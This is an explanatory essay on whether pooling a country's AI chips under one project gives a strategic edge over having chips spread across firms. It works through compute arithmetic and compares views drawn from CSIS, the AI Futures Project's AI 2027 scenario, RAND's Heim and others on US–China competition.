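# Does a state that pools its AI chips gain an edge over one whose chips are spread across companies?

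## What it means to pool a country's AI chips

Pooling a country's AI chips means bringing chips held by many owners under one direction. AI chips are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy statement by one of the leading AI companies, calls access to these chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. A handful of companies design them, many organisations own or rent them, and in most countries no single body decides what they work on. A government could pool them by buying them, obliging their owners to share them, moving them to one place, or merging the companies that use them.

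The debate about pooling mostly concerns the United States, where competing firms hold a large stock of chips, and China, which has a much smaller stock and a government with more power to direct it. The reasoning applies to any pair of states. One question is how pooling affects what a state can do with a fixed stock of chips, and a separate question is whether pooling can make up for a smaller stock.

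### Chips, clusters and compute

An AI chip carries out many calculations at the same time. This suits AI because most of the computation in building and running a model can be done in parallel (Dean, 2025, *Compute Forecast*). Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known AI chips, and Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend do the same kind of work.

Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations. Analysts measure it either as a stock of chips or as the work that the stock does over time. Converting one measure to the other requires the chips' utilisation, the fraction of their possible work that they actually do, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Dean estimates that one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, 100,000 of them would perform roughly 10²⁷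 operations in four months. At 30 percent utilisation they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶, which Dean thought was the largest training run that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could have managed in 2024.

Some AI chips are much more powerful than others, so a plain count is misleading. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), for example, estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. Analysts usually account for this by converting chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

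H100-equivalents are calculated from chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy for performance in use. Dean instead uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of a model can run at once, because a model that produces text piece by piece must repeatedly read data from memory. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ in how many copies they can run.

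A cluster joins many AI chips with fast links so that they can work on one job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest clusters, which it defines as systems on one contiguous campus that can support training large models. The biggest in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since the first phase of Colossus opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

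China has fewer and weaker chips, largely because US and allied export controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The chip rules date from October 7, 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records, and Washington has both loosened and tightened them since. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which the government had previously presumed it would refuse. In November, another rule covered Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides such companies with more than a set amount of compute. By Dean's figures, that threshold equals only about 760 H100s.

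### Three uses of the same chips

Training is the computation that produces a model, including the experiments that precede the final run. In a large run, thousands of chips adjust one shared set of numbers and must exchange results constantly, so developers group them in clusters. Developers train to produce frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time.

Inference is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers or acts. Each person's question can be answered independently, so separate groups of chips in different cities can serve different people. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, such as writing and testing a program for hours. Agents also use inference, but one task can require far more of it than a chatbot question, and the number of agents running need not depend on how many people are sending requests.

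All three uses compete for the same hardware. Dean estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 40 percent of its compute for training runs, 20 percent for generating artificial training data and 4 percent for research experiments. Together these make up training in the broad sense, at 64 percent. Serving outside users took 33 percent, models that helped with OpenAI's own research took about 1 percent, and monitoring took the rest. For a leading company at the end of 2027, Dean projected 77 percent for training in the broad sense, 13 percent for outside users and 6 percent for automated research. Both splits are Dean's best guesses, and the later one assumes very rapid progress. Customer demand may instead push up the share for outside users. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply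 them.

### Four degrees of centralisation

"Centralising" a state's compute can mean state ownership, a shared scheduling platform, a single physical site, or a single project with one staff. A state can have any of these without the others.

State ownership pools legal title to the chips. The government can refuse to sell them and can set terms for their use, but ministries, universities and state companies may each still run their own machines for their own purposes. In the private sector, too, the company using the chips may not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of the original Colossus data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. The deal transferred the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents but not their ownership. A government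 that wanted title would have to buy or seize most of the existing chips, since Pilz and colleagues found that companies held about 80 percent of the capacity in their worldwide sample in 2025.

A shared scheduling platform is software that takes jobs from many users and sends them to free chips at many sites. It pools access and idle time, while the chips keep their owners and locations. A chip that would have sat unused overnight in one province can work for a customer in another, so utilisation may rise without anyone buying new chips. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas likens China's national computing network to an electrical grid. The comparison holds for small, separate jobs. It fits a large training run less well, because power from separate stations adds up on a grid, whereas sharing a job queue does not turn ten distant clusters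 of 10,000 chips into one cluster of 100,000.

Putting chips at a single site, with the links between them and a shared power supply, makes it possible to run the largest single job. It doesn't determine who runs that job, and a cloud company's campus may have hundreds of tenants. Concentration also puts a heavy load on one part of the electricity network. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) projected that the United States could gather 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, drawing 7.4 gigawatts, more than the average consumption of New York City. They thought that a determined government could find the power.

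In a single project with one staff, the same leaders choose which experiments to run and which model to train, and researchers who would otherwise hide their results from competitors share code, data and failures. The project's chips can have different owners and be in different places. OpenAI, for example, has one staff, and in 2024 it used chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Proposals for a national AI project often combine pooling with other measures. Berg and Ho describe an American version with three features: the government initiates it, private compute is consolidated under it, and spending reaches a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks, between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. Only the consolidation is pooling, while the spending buys more chips. A gain from having more chips wouldn't show that a country benefits from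 combining the chips it already has.

### The arithmetic of shares

A country's leading project is the developer with the most compute for frontier work. The leading share, s, is the fraction of the country's total compute, T, that this project can use, so the project's compute is s × T.

The share s has to measure the compute a developer uses, not what its parent company owns. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's best guess is that its frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, used slightly less than half of that. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute developers use separately. State ownership or a national platform raises s only if whoever controls the chips lets one developer use a larger share of them.

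Country B's leading project matches country A's when

s_B × T_B = s_A × T_A

Dividing both sides by s_A × T_B gives T_A / T_B = s_B / s_A. B can direct at most all of its chips to one project, so s_B is at most 1, and B can match A only if A's total is at most 1/s_A times B's. The more thinly A spreads its chips, the larger the shortfall B can offset.

Suppose A has 100 units of compute split equally among five firms, so its leading project has 20. B has only 25 units but puts 80 percent of them into one project, which also has 20. The table also shows the case where B has as many chips as A and pools them all.

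| | Total compute | Leading share | Leading project | Outside the leading project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, five equal firms | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| B, smaller total | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| B, equal total, full pooling | 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

B has matched A's best-equipped developer with a quarter of A's chips. As the last column shows, this leaves B 5 units for every other company, university and ministry, while A has 80, enough for four more projects as large as B's only one. B is also close to the minimum it needs, since with fewer than 20 units in total it could not match A's leader even by pooling everything. That minimum depends on how A's chips are divided. If A's five firms merged into two equal ones, A's leading project would have 50 units, or 50 percent of A's chips, and B could not match it even by pooling all 25 of its own.

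The example's leading share of 20 percent is realistic. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute of the largest American project by four to five, which implies that the project now has 20 to 25 percent of the country's compute. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies the same arithmetic to a forecast in which China directs two thirds of its compute to one national project and still ends up somewhat behind the American leader.

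The formula assumes that every unit is equally well used, so it may overstate either side's computing power. If B's pooled chips ran at 30 percent utilisation and A's at 40 percent, B's 20 units would do only as much work as 15 of A's.

In the table's last row, the two countries have equal totals. Full pooling gives B a project of 100 units, five times as large as any in A. If training on that scale produces a better model, B gains a model that none of A's firms could train alone. Both countries still have 100 units that could answer questions or run agents, though A's are split among five firms and B's are managed together. Pooling might let B keep its chips busier, but it doesn't add any, and each unit that B's project spends on training is unavailable to users.

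### What would count as an edge

Whether B is better off depends on what "strategic edge" means. It could mean having the best model first. Harithas describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, will dominate for generations. In that case, the size of the leading project, s × T, matters most. An edge could instead mean the widest use of AI across the economy, in factories, hospitals and offices. Then T matters more, along with businesses' willingness to adopt AI.

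An edge could also mean having the most AI agents at work. RAND treats AI systems as virtual employees whose number depends directly on a country's compute, so ten times the compute supports about ten times the workforce. The edge then depends on T if the agents are spread across the economy. If a government wants them all on one task, such as AI research itself, the number a single project can use also matters, so the edge depends on s as well.

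There are three competing views about which of these quantities is decisive. The AI Futures Project and Harithas hold that it is the largest single pool, because a country's strength in AI depends on how much compute one developer can use. RAND emphasizes the national total, since a country with few chips can still build one competitive model but cannot deploy AI as widely or support as many developers. The third view is that competing firms make better use of chips. It draws on arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which warns that a merged project could bring more bureaucracy, less innovation and narrower access to AI services, but leaves open whether the slowdown would outweigh the speed gained from combining compute.

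## The view that the largest single pool decides

If the largest single pool decides, a state with fewer chips might keep up by giving most of them to one developer. People who hold this view disagree about how much compute that developer needs. Barath Harithas of CSIS describes something like a threshold, where a laboratory with enough chips to train a frontier model can compete and a rival's extra chips matter much less. The AI Futures Project sees no such threshold and expects the developer with more compute to keep progressing faster. A threshold would help the smaller state, which would only have to reach it, but without one the larger state could stay ahead by pooling its own chips.

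### Enough for one laboratory

Harithas argues that the United States restricts chip exports to hold back China's AI, so the controls should be judged by what Chinese laboratories can train. He treats compute as the main measure of the contest, but thinks whether at least one Chinese laboratory can match the American leaders matters more than the national total. When he wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, at xAI's site in Memphis. Matching them would have taken only about 2 percent of the 4.6 million AI chips he projected for China by the end of 2025. He thought China could probably build such a cluster already, and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000, 500,000 or even 1 million chips.

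He compares this with nuclear deterrence. A state can deter a rival that has many more warheads, as long as it has enough to do unacceptable damage in return. By the same reasoning, one well-equipped Chinese laboratory could keep China in contention even if the United States had five.

The analogy weakens over time because the number of warheads that deters an attack changes slowly, whereas the number of chips used to train a frontier model has risen fast. Harithas puts it at roughly 25,000 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and cites expert estimates that a single model could take millions by 2030. He accepts that concentration "will hit a wall" at that scale. A model that took 3 million chips would occupy about 65 percent of the stock he projected for China in 2025, and one that took 5 million would exceed it. China's stock is also growing, so pooling would stop being enough only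 if the largest training runs grew faster than the stock. In Harithas's view, export controls cannot keep every chip out of China, but they can raise the number it needs to compete beyond what smuggled, downgraded and home-made chips can together supply.

His figures count chips without adjusting for their power, which overstates China's capacity. If three of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs do the work of one Nvidia B200, as RAND estimates, then matching a cluster of 1 million B200s would take 3 million Ascends. Harithas projected only 1.9 million Huawei chips in China by the end of 2025. China may therefore be closer to the limit than he suggests.

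Harithas also expects Beijing to hide its largest clusters. A data centre beside an aluminium smelter or a hydroelectric dam could pass for ordinary heavy industry, and he thinks the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance one to two years late. He is guessing how a Chinese planner would reason, and he doesn't identify any such site. If he is right, analysts could infer little about China's largest pool from outside estimates of its total.

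### A larger pool moves faster

The AI Futures Project expected the United States to have five times as much compute as China, but expected China to trail by only three to six months. Its essay *Why America Wins* attributes the small gap to both countries dividing their chips among many companies and uses. The essay estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Google, probably the American company with the most, had about 15 percent of the world total and did not use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, had barely 1 percent. A Chinese project could therefore grow to ten times DeepSeek's size using chips China already had.

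The essay supposes that China starts to concentrate its compute in 2026 and soon has 10 of its 15 percentage points in one national project. That would equal or come close to the American leader's share at the time of writing, which the authors put at 10 to 15 percent. But they expected the leader to reach 15 to 20 percent by 2026 or 2027, one and a half to two times the Chinese project's share, because they thought companies' compute was more likely to concentrate than to disperse. The predicted American lead therefore depends on the market concentrating American chips, as well as on the larger American total. If China pooled all 15 points, it would match a leader with 15 percent but still trail one with 20.

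The paper treats these assumptions as generous to China. They are that Washington keeps enforcing its chip controls poorly, that China centralises most of its compute within about a year, and that the United States hardly centralises at all. If any of these were wrong, the American lead would be larger.

One objection is that talented researchers can make up for missing chips. China graduates about twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States, and better methods let a developer get more from the same hardware. The essay replies that methods leak between companies and countries through published papers, hiring and study of the models themselves, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in the supply of top researchers makes progress only 25 times as fast, because experiments must wait for chips.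 On that scale, two to four times as much talent would do little for China. The model forecasts conditions that nobody has observed, so it reflects the group's belief that compute is the bottleneck but cannot confirm it.

Leaks also weaken the case for the largest pool. If competitors can copy a leader's methods within months, its extra compute gives it only a short lead. A short lead is decisive only if a great deal happens during it. The authors expect that it will, forecasting that AI systems will begin to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027 and 2028. They agree that if this happens in the 2030s instead, China will be in a strong position, since by then it may be making advanced chips in large numbers.

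### Two mergers in a scenario

The same group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed fictional scenario in which two invented companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, lead in the United States and China respectively. The group says it aimed for predictive accuracy and was not recommending anything. The scenario gives numbers for both a Chinese and an American merger, so it serves as a worked example of the view.

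In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader decides to nationalise AI research. Companies first share ideas, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. The collective now uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to one site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

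Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes why the shares are not higher. Much of the remaining compute runs services such as social networks' recommendation systems, and much of it is in small, scattered clusters. Some companies have already secured chips for other purposes and don't want to give them all up. The collective can still use chips that are far apart, because by the end of the year one campus trains a new model, another generates data for it, and a third runs experiments.

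When a country's stock of AI chips is growing quickly, its government can pool much of it by steering new deliveries, without taking existing chips away from their users. In the story, China's stock doubles in about a year, so new chips soon make up half of it. Sending 80 percent of them to Tianwan puts about 2 million H100-equivalents there by February 2027, or 40 percent of all Chinese AI compute.

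Pooling alone does not let China catch up. In February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model, which the collective uses to improve its own systems. By August DeepCent is two months behind but progressing at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. At that point China has 10 percent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and American companies together have 70 percent. The main text gives DeepCent almost all of China's share, while the figures in the notes add up to three quarters of it.

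In one of the story's two endings, the American merger happens in November 2027. OpenBrain has lost time by replacing a dangerous model with a safer one, and the president wants to protect its lead. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their chief executives agree to support the plan in return for concessions, including places in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's share.

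The table compares these figures with the essay's. The American share for 2026 comes from Dean's compute forecast for the scenario, and the Chinese project's share for that year is half of China's 12 percent.

| Percent of world AI compute | China's total | China's leading project | America's leading project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2024 estimate | 15 | about 1 | 10–15 |
| AI Futures Project, 2027 forecast | 15 | 10 | 15–20 |
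| AI 2027, mid-2026 | 12 | almost 6 | about 14 |
| AI 2027, August 2027 | 10 | 7.5–10 | 20 |
| AI 2027, after the American merger | 10 | 7.5–10 | 50 |

In the story, China pools most of the chips it can and still has no more than half the leader's compute. The United States has far more left to pool and can undo China's gain in one step. But the fivefold advantage takes effect slowly. Three months after the merger, OpenBrain's best system speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, and DeepCent's by 150.

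### The predictions and the events of 2026

China has not carried out the merger of AI developers that the scenario imagined for 2026. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition among the developers, and *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the country's system "managed pluralism". The number of developers has been growing. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, in The Information, reports that three large companies from other parts of the technology industry have started to build their own models.

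DeepSeek, one of the real companies behind the fictional DeepCent, was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with backing from Tencent, another Chinese AI developer (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). If DeepSeek spends much of that money on compute, its share of China's chips could rise without a state merger.

China's situation in 2026 fits this view well. In November, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's technology giants had doubled their AI spending to $139 billion, while DeepSeek's founder said that the company "simply can't afford to train the largest models". A country can evidently spend heavily on AI and still leave one of its best laboratories short of money. Pooling chips would fix that shortage only if the government also paid the bills or gave the chips away.

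The progress of Chinese companies fits this view less well. The scenario put the best Chinese laboratory about six months behind in mid-2026, before its merger had any effect. A review from that year, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, placed the latest DeepSeek and Alibaba models three to six months behind the leading American ones. Chinese companies had therefore stayed at least as close as in the scenario while competing with one another.

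The merger could still come later than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's mid-2026 events would happen in early 2027. But a government's decision to merge companies need not follow the pace of technical progress, so the slower pace is a weak reason to expect a merger.

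The idea of an American merger predates the scenario. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted one in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the ironic quotation marks are his), Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He thought the legal form might be a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the government, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing.

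Aschenbrenner wanted a Western effort to "use every GPU we can find", but he argued mainly that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Someone could accept both arguments and still doubt that combining chips speeds up progress. His plan also combines pooling with enormous spending on new chips.

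The United States had no such project by late 2026, although his deadline has not passed. The administration has instead discussed public stakes in AI companies. President Trump spoke in June of a public "partnership" in them, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). He later told TIME that the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The precedent is Intel, where the government bought about 9.9 percent of the common stock but took no board seat. A stake like that would leave each company in charge of its own chips. Even so, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, opposed the idea in September, as BOL News reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

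Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team expected governments to treat AI companies as strategic industries, much like uranium miners, without fully nationalising them.

### What must be true for the view to hold

Pooling chips gives a state a decisive edge only if one project can turn the extra compute into a better model, chips from many owners can work together, and the state can direct them.

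This view requires returns to scale within a single project that last long enough to matter. In *AI 2027*, a project with about half the compute moves at half the speed, but that is an assumption, not an observation. A review of 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, gives some reason for doubt. The group had imagined American competitors three to nine months behind the leader, but found the top companies within two months of one another. Its best guess was also that none of them had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, even though total compute had grown roughly as expected. The group stressed that companies reveal little about their training runs. If the guess is right, the extra chips went to other work, such as running experiments, generating data and serving users. That would weaken the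 case for one enormous cluster more than the case for one large project, which could also use extra chips for experiments.

The chips must also be able to work together. China would have to combine Nvidia chips of several generations with Huawei's, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that such mixtures are hard to connect efficiently. They need more complicated software, which runs more slowly and fails more often. In the scenario, China solves this in about a month by assigning the problem to the stolen American model, which a real project might not have. Distance is another difficulty. OpenBrain's campuses are spread across the United States in the story, and billions of dollars' worth of fibre-optic cable lets them work almost as one. Harithas cites reports that China already trains models across several data centres, but he says that doing this well would require breakthroughs in methods that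 let each site keep working without waiting for the others.

Finally, the state must be able to decide who uses the chips. Chinese leaders believe they can. In February 2026 Xi Jinping told business people, researchers and officials that China should make full use of its advantage in concentrating resources on major projects, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of reporting by The New York Times. He was visiting a technology park near Beijing that has hundreds of companies, where the city offers companies free computing power. The state is directing compute there, but it is spreading it across companies instead of pooling it. A single project on the scale described in *Why America Wins* would need two thirds of the national stock of chips, and the government would have to refuse those chips to companies that need them for their own products. An American president would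 face chip owners with more power to resist. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a political and legal "nightmare" if the chief executives fought a merger, so in their story the president buys them off.

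## The view that the national total decides

Chips that a government gives to one project are no longer available to the rest of the country. People who think the national total decides see this as a serious drawback, because they expect a country's strength to come from everything its chips are used for. Lennart Heim, who researches compute and AI policy, set out the argument in a RAND commentary on Chinese models in the spring of 2025. He expected those models to match American ones within the year, but thought this would matter little strategically because the United States would still own far more chips.

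### From one model to a workforce

Heim first explains why a country short of chips can still build a competitive model. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a much smaller stock can cover one high-priority effort. Dean's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 suggest how small the fraction could be. If a leading project has 20 percent of its country's compute and uses 40 percent of that for training runs, the runs take 8 percent of the national total. Adding experiments and the production of artificial training data raises the figure to about 13 percent.

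China had enough chips for this partly because export controls had failed. Heim reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. By his estimate, they gave China as much computing power as 1 million H100s. That is ten times what Dean thought OpenAI needed for its largest possible run in 2024, although Huawei's chips are harder to combine in large clusters.

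A manufacturer with few production lines can make a flagship product, but only in small numbers and at a higher cost per unit. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over a larger output and can afford to try new products. In AI, training is the fixed cost and inference is the production. A country with less compute may therefore have an excellent model but be unable to run it for many people. Heim adds that it can support fewer frontier developers, train fewer models at once and sell fewer AI services abroad.

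The comparison is weakest on that last point, because anyone can download an open-weight model at almost no cost and run it on their own chips. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* reports that many American companies have started experimenting with Chinese open-weight models, running them on American platforms. China can gain foreign users this way without supplying the hardware, but it gains less money and control than it would by running the service itself. The foreign chips also don't help a Chinese hospital that cannot get enough compute.

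Heim ends his argument with a comparison to virtual employees. He expects the larger American virtual workforce to be useful in fields as varied as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Its output would strengthen the economy, and the advantage would grow over time. He puts American compute at roughly ten times China's, but the chart in his commentary shows 77 percent for the United States and 12 percent for China, a ratio of a little over six to one.

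The number of AI employees follows the number of chips only if both countries' models need about the same compute for the same job, which may not be true. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, described Chinese laboratories as focused on cutting the cost of running models and getting more from limited compute. If their models needed half as much compute per task, a tenfold gap in chips would become a fivefold gap in AI employees. But American companies can adopt efficient methods too, and a method that doubles the output of every chip adds most to the country with the most chips.

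The AI employees also need useful work, which depends on businesses and governments as much as on hardware, so a country could have the larger total and still put it to worse use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats applications as a separate level of the contest, alongside compute and models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises American policy debates for concentrating on semiconductors, frontier models and cloud infrastructure, and calls for strategists to consider industrial capacity.

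### What pooling costs everyone else

Pooling adds no chips, so it leaves less compute for the rest of the country. How much less depends on the share of the stock that the leading project takes. Country A again has 100 units of compute, with 20 in its best project and 80 elsewhere. Country B has 25 units and can divide them in several ways.

| B's leading project | Left for the rest of B | A's advantage in the leading project | A's advantage everywhere else |
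|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 2 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 1.3 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 20 | 5 | none | 16 to 1 |

If B divides its chips in the same proportions as A, it is behind by four to one both at the frontier and everywhere else. If B instead puts 20 units into one project, it closes the gap at the frontier but widens it to sixteen to one everywhere else. If each unit can run 10,000 AI workers, A then has 800,000 for its companies, hospitals and ministries, and B has 50,000. The last few units B adds to the project take the largest share of what remains for everyone else, and going from 15 to 20 halves it.

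B could wait until its model is finished and then switch the project's 20 units to running it. All 25 of its units would then serve the economy, compared with 80 in A, narrowing the gap to about three to one. But B's project would then be idle while A's best project trained the next model. Training and running models are also becoming harder to separate. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim notes that developers already use finished models to produce data and feedback for new ones. If training comes to require more inference of this kind, B's project will need more chips to keep up and will have fewer to release.

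Better scheduling could get more work out of B's 25 units, but it could not close a gap of this size. To match A's computation, B's chips would have to be four times as busy. If A's chips ran at 30 percent utilisation, B's would have to run at 120 percent, which is impossible.

Europe's total computing power is too small for pooling to help, even at the frontier. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the Amazon-Anthropic cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana, so a European project that took them all over would still be smaller than a single American site.

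A government that accepts Heim's argument would do better to get more chips running, and the same Carnegie Endowment paper examines what slows this down. Its financial model covers a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay costs the owner about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the data centre's lifetime value, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. The authors estimate that a major project takes about 24 months to start operating in the United States and 42 in Germany, so faster permits and grid connections could add more compute than cheaper power. They warn that the exact figures rest on contestable assumptions. They also want democracies to build up their compute together, which would increase the coalition's total without pooling their chips in a single project.

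### The argument in 2026

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, applied similar reasoning to the global market in *Voltcraft*, a report on AI as an industrial contest. In an August 2026 interview about the report with the newsletter and podcast Faster, Please!, he said that frontier models are becoming cheaper to run, but that using them at scale still takes enormous numbers of chips. He therefore thinks the contest depends on who can build and install computing power around the world.

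Fedasiuk estimates that the American system produces about 20 times as much compute as China's. He thinks the ratio could fall to eight by 2028, when China might be able to meet a third of its own demand. His 20-to-one ratio is compatible with Heim's ten-to-one ratio because Fedasiuk measures production, while Heim measures the chips each country already has. Fedasiuk also warns that the comparison depends on whether analysts count chips, the electricity they draw or the calculations they perform. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so counting by power would make China look stronger than counting by performance.

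Fedasiuk's total also includes chips abroad. He wants American-designed chips in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Japan before China can supply those markets, and he accepts that some buyers in Singapore might have to be supplied before some in Des Moines. Those exports could bring the United States influence and revenue, but a chip used by a company in Singapore isn't running AI employees in Iowa. His preferred solution is for American cloud companies to operate many of the foreign data centres and reserve part of their capacity for American work.

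Anthropic made a related case in its May 2026 policy paper. It divided the contest with China into four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It called compute essential to all four and cited an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The comparison leaves out other chipmakers on both sides. It also understates the compute that Chinese laboratories can use, because it omits the smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres that, by Anthropic's own account, help them keep up.

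Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants Washington to restrict, and it sells the kind of American AI it wants the government to promote abroad. Its paper also departs from Heim's view by ranking the intelligence of models above the other three fronts. Heim had called a narrow gap between models neither permanent nor strategically decisive. Anthropic expects the best models to have the largest geopolitical effects and to drive adoption, though it concedes that China could make up for having slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster.

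Fedasiuk is also less certain than Heim that the frontier is secondary. When asked whether the race for the best model could turn out to matter most in the contest, he said he could imagine it. He could also imagine a government-led AGI project, and wondered how it would coexist with the private companies that have come to rely on AI. Those companies are among the users of the 80 units in the example.

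### If the best model helps to build the next one

The main objection to Heim's view is that a frontier model may be able to do AI research. If so, the project that has it first can use it to build a better model, and then use that one to build the next. B's single project might pull ahead this way while most of A's chips were answering customers' questions, soon leaving A with a larger but less capable AI workforce. The AI Futures Project expects this kind of feedback, which is why it pays so much attention to the compute inside one project.

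Anthropic replies that research itself uses a lot of compute, and the AI Futures Project says the same of research done by humans. AI systems doing research would need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, likewise argues that the country with the strongest compute base can train, deploy and experiment more, and that these advantages will probably reinforce one another.

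This reply doesn't show that the national total is the right measure, because each developer runs its own experiments. A's other 80 units help its leading project only if discoveries spread between companies or the leader can get some of those chips. If the leader can get them, A has a large reserve. It could raise its best project from 20 units to 30, more than B owns, and still have 70 for everything else. The reserve would help little if A noticed B's progress too late or could not persuade its companies to give up their chips.

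There is still little evidence that a compute advantage compounds. CNAS expected the gap between American and Chinese models to widen as export controls took effect, and noted that DeepSeek's R1 had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 appeared. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", so the gap between the models had not clearly grown, although Anthropic believed the gap in compute was widening.

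Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories keep up by evading the controls and copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It thinks that stopping both could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Heim argues that they can keep up because one competitive model takes only a small part of a country's compute. Both explanations may be true, but they have different implications for pooling. A project that keeps up by copying would find progress harder once it drew level, however many chips it had, because there would be no better model to copy.

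## The view that competing firms make better use of chips

People who favour competition expect several rival developers to find better methods and better uses for chips than a single project would with the same number of chips. Chip counts, whether for one project or a whole country, tend to leave out this difference. If they are right, a state that pools a fixed stock of chips gets larger training runs but slower progress, and a state with a smaller stock faces that slowdown on top of its shortage.

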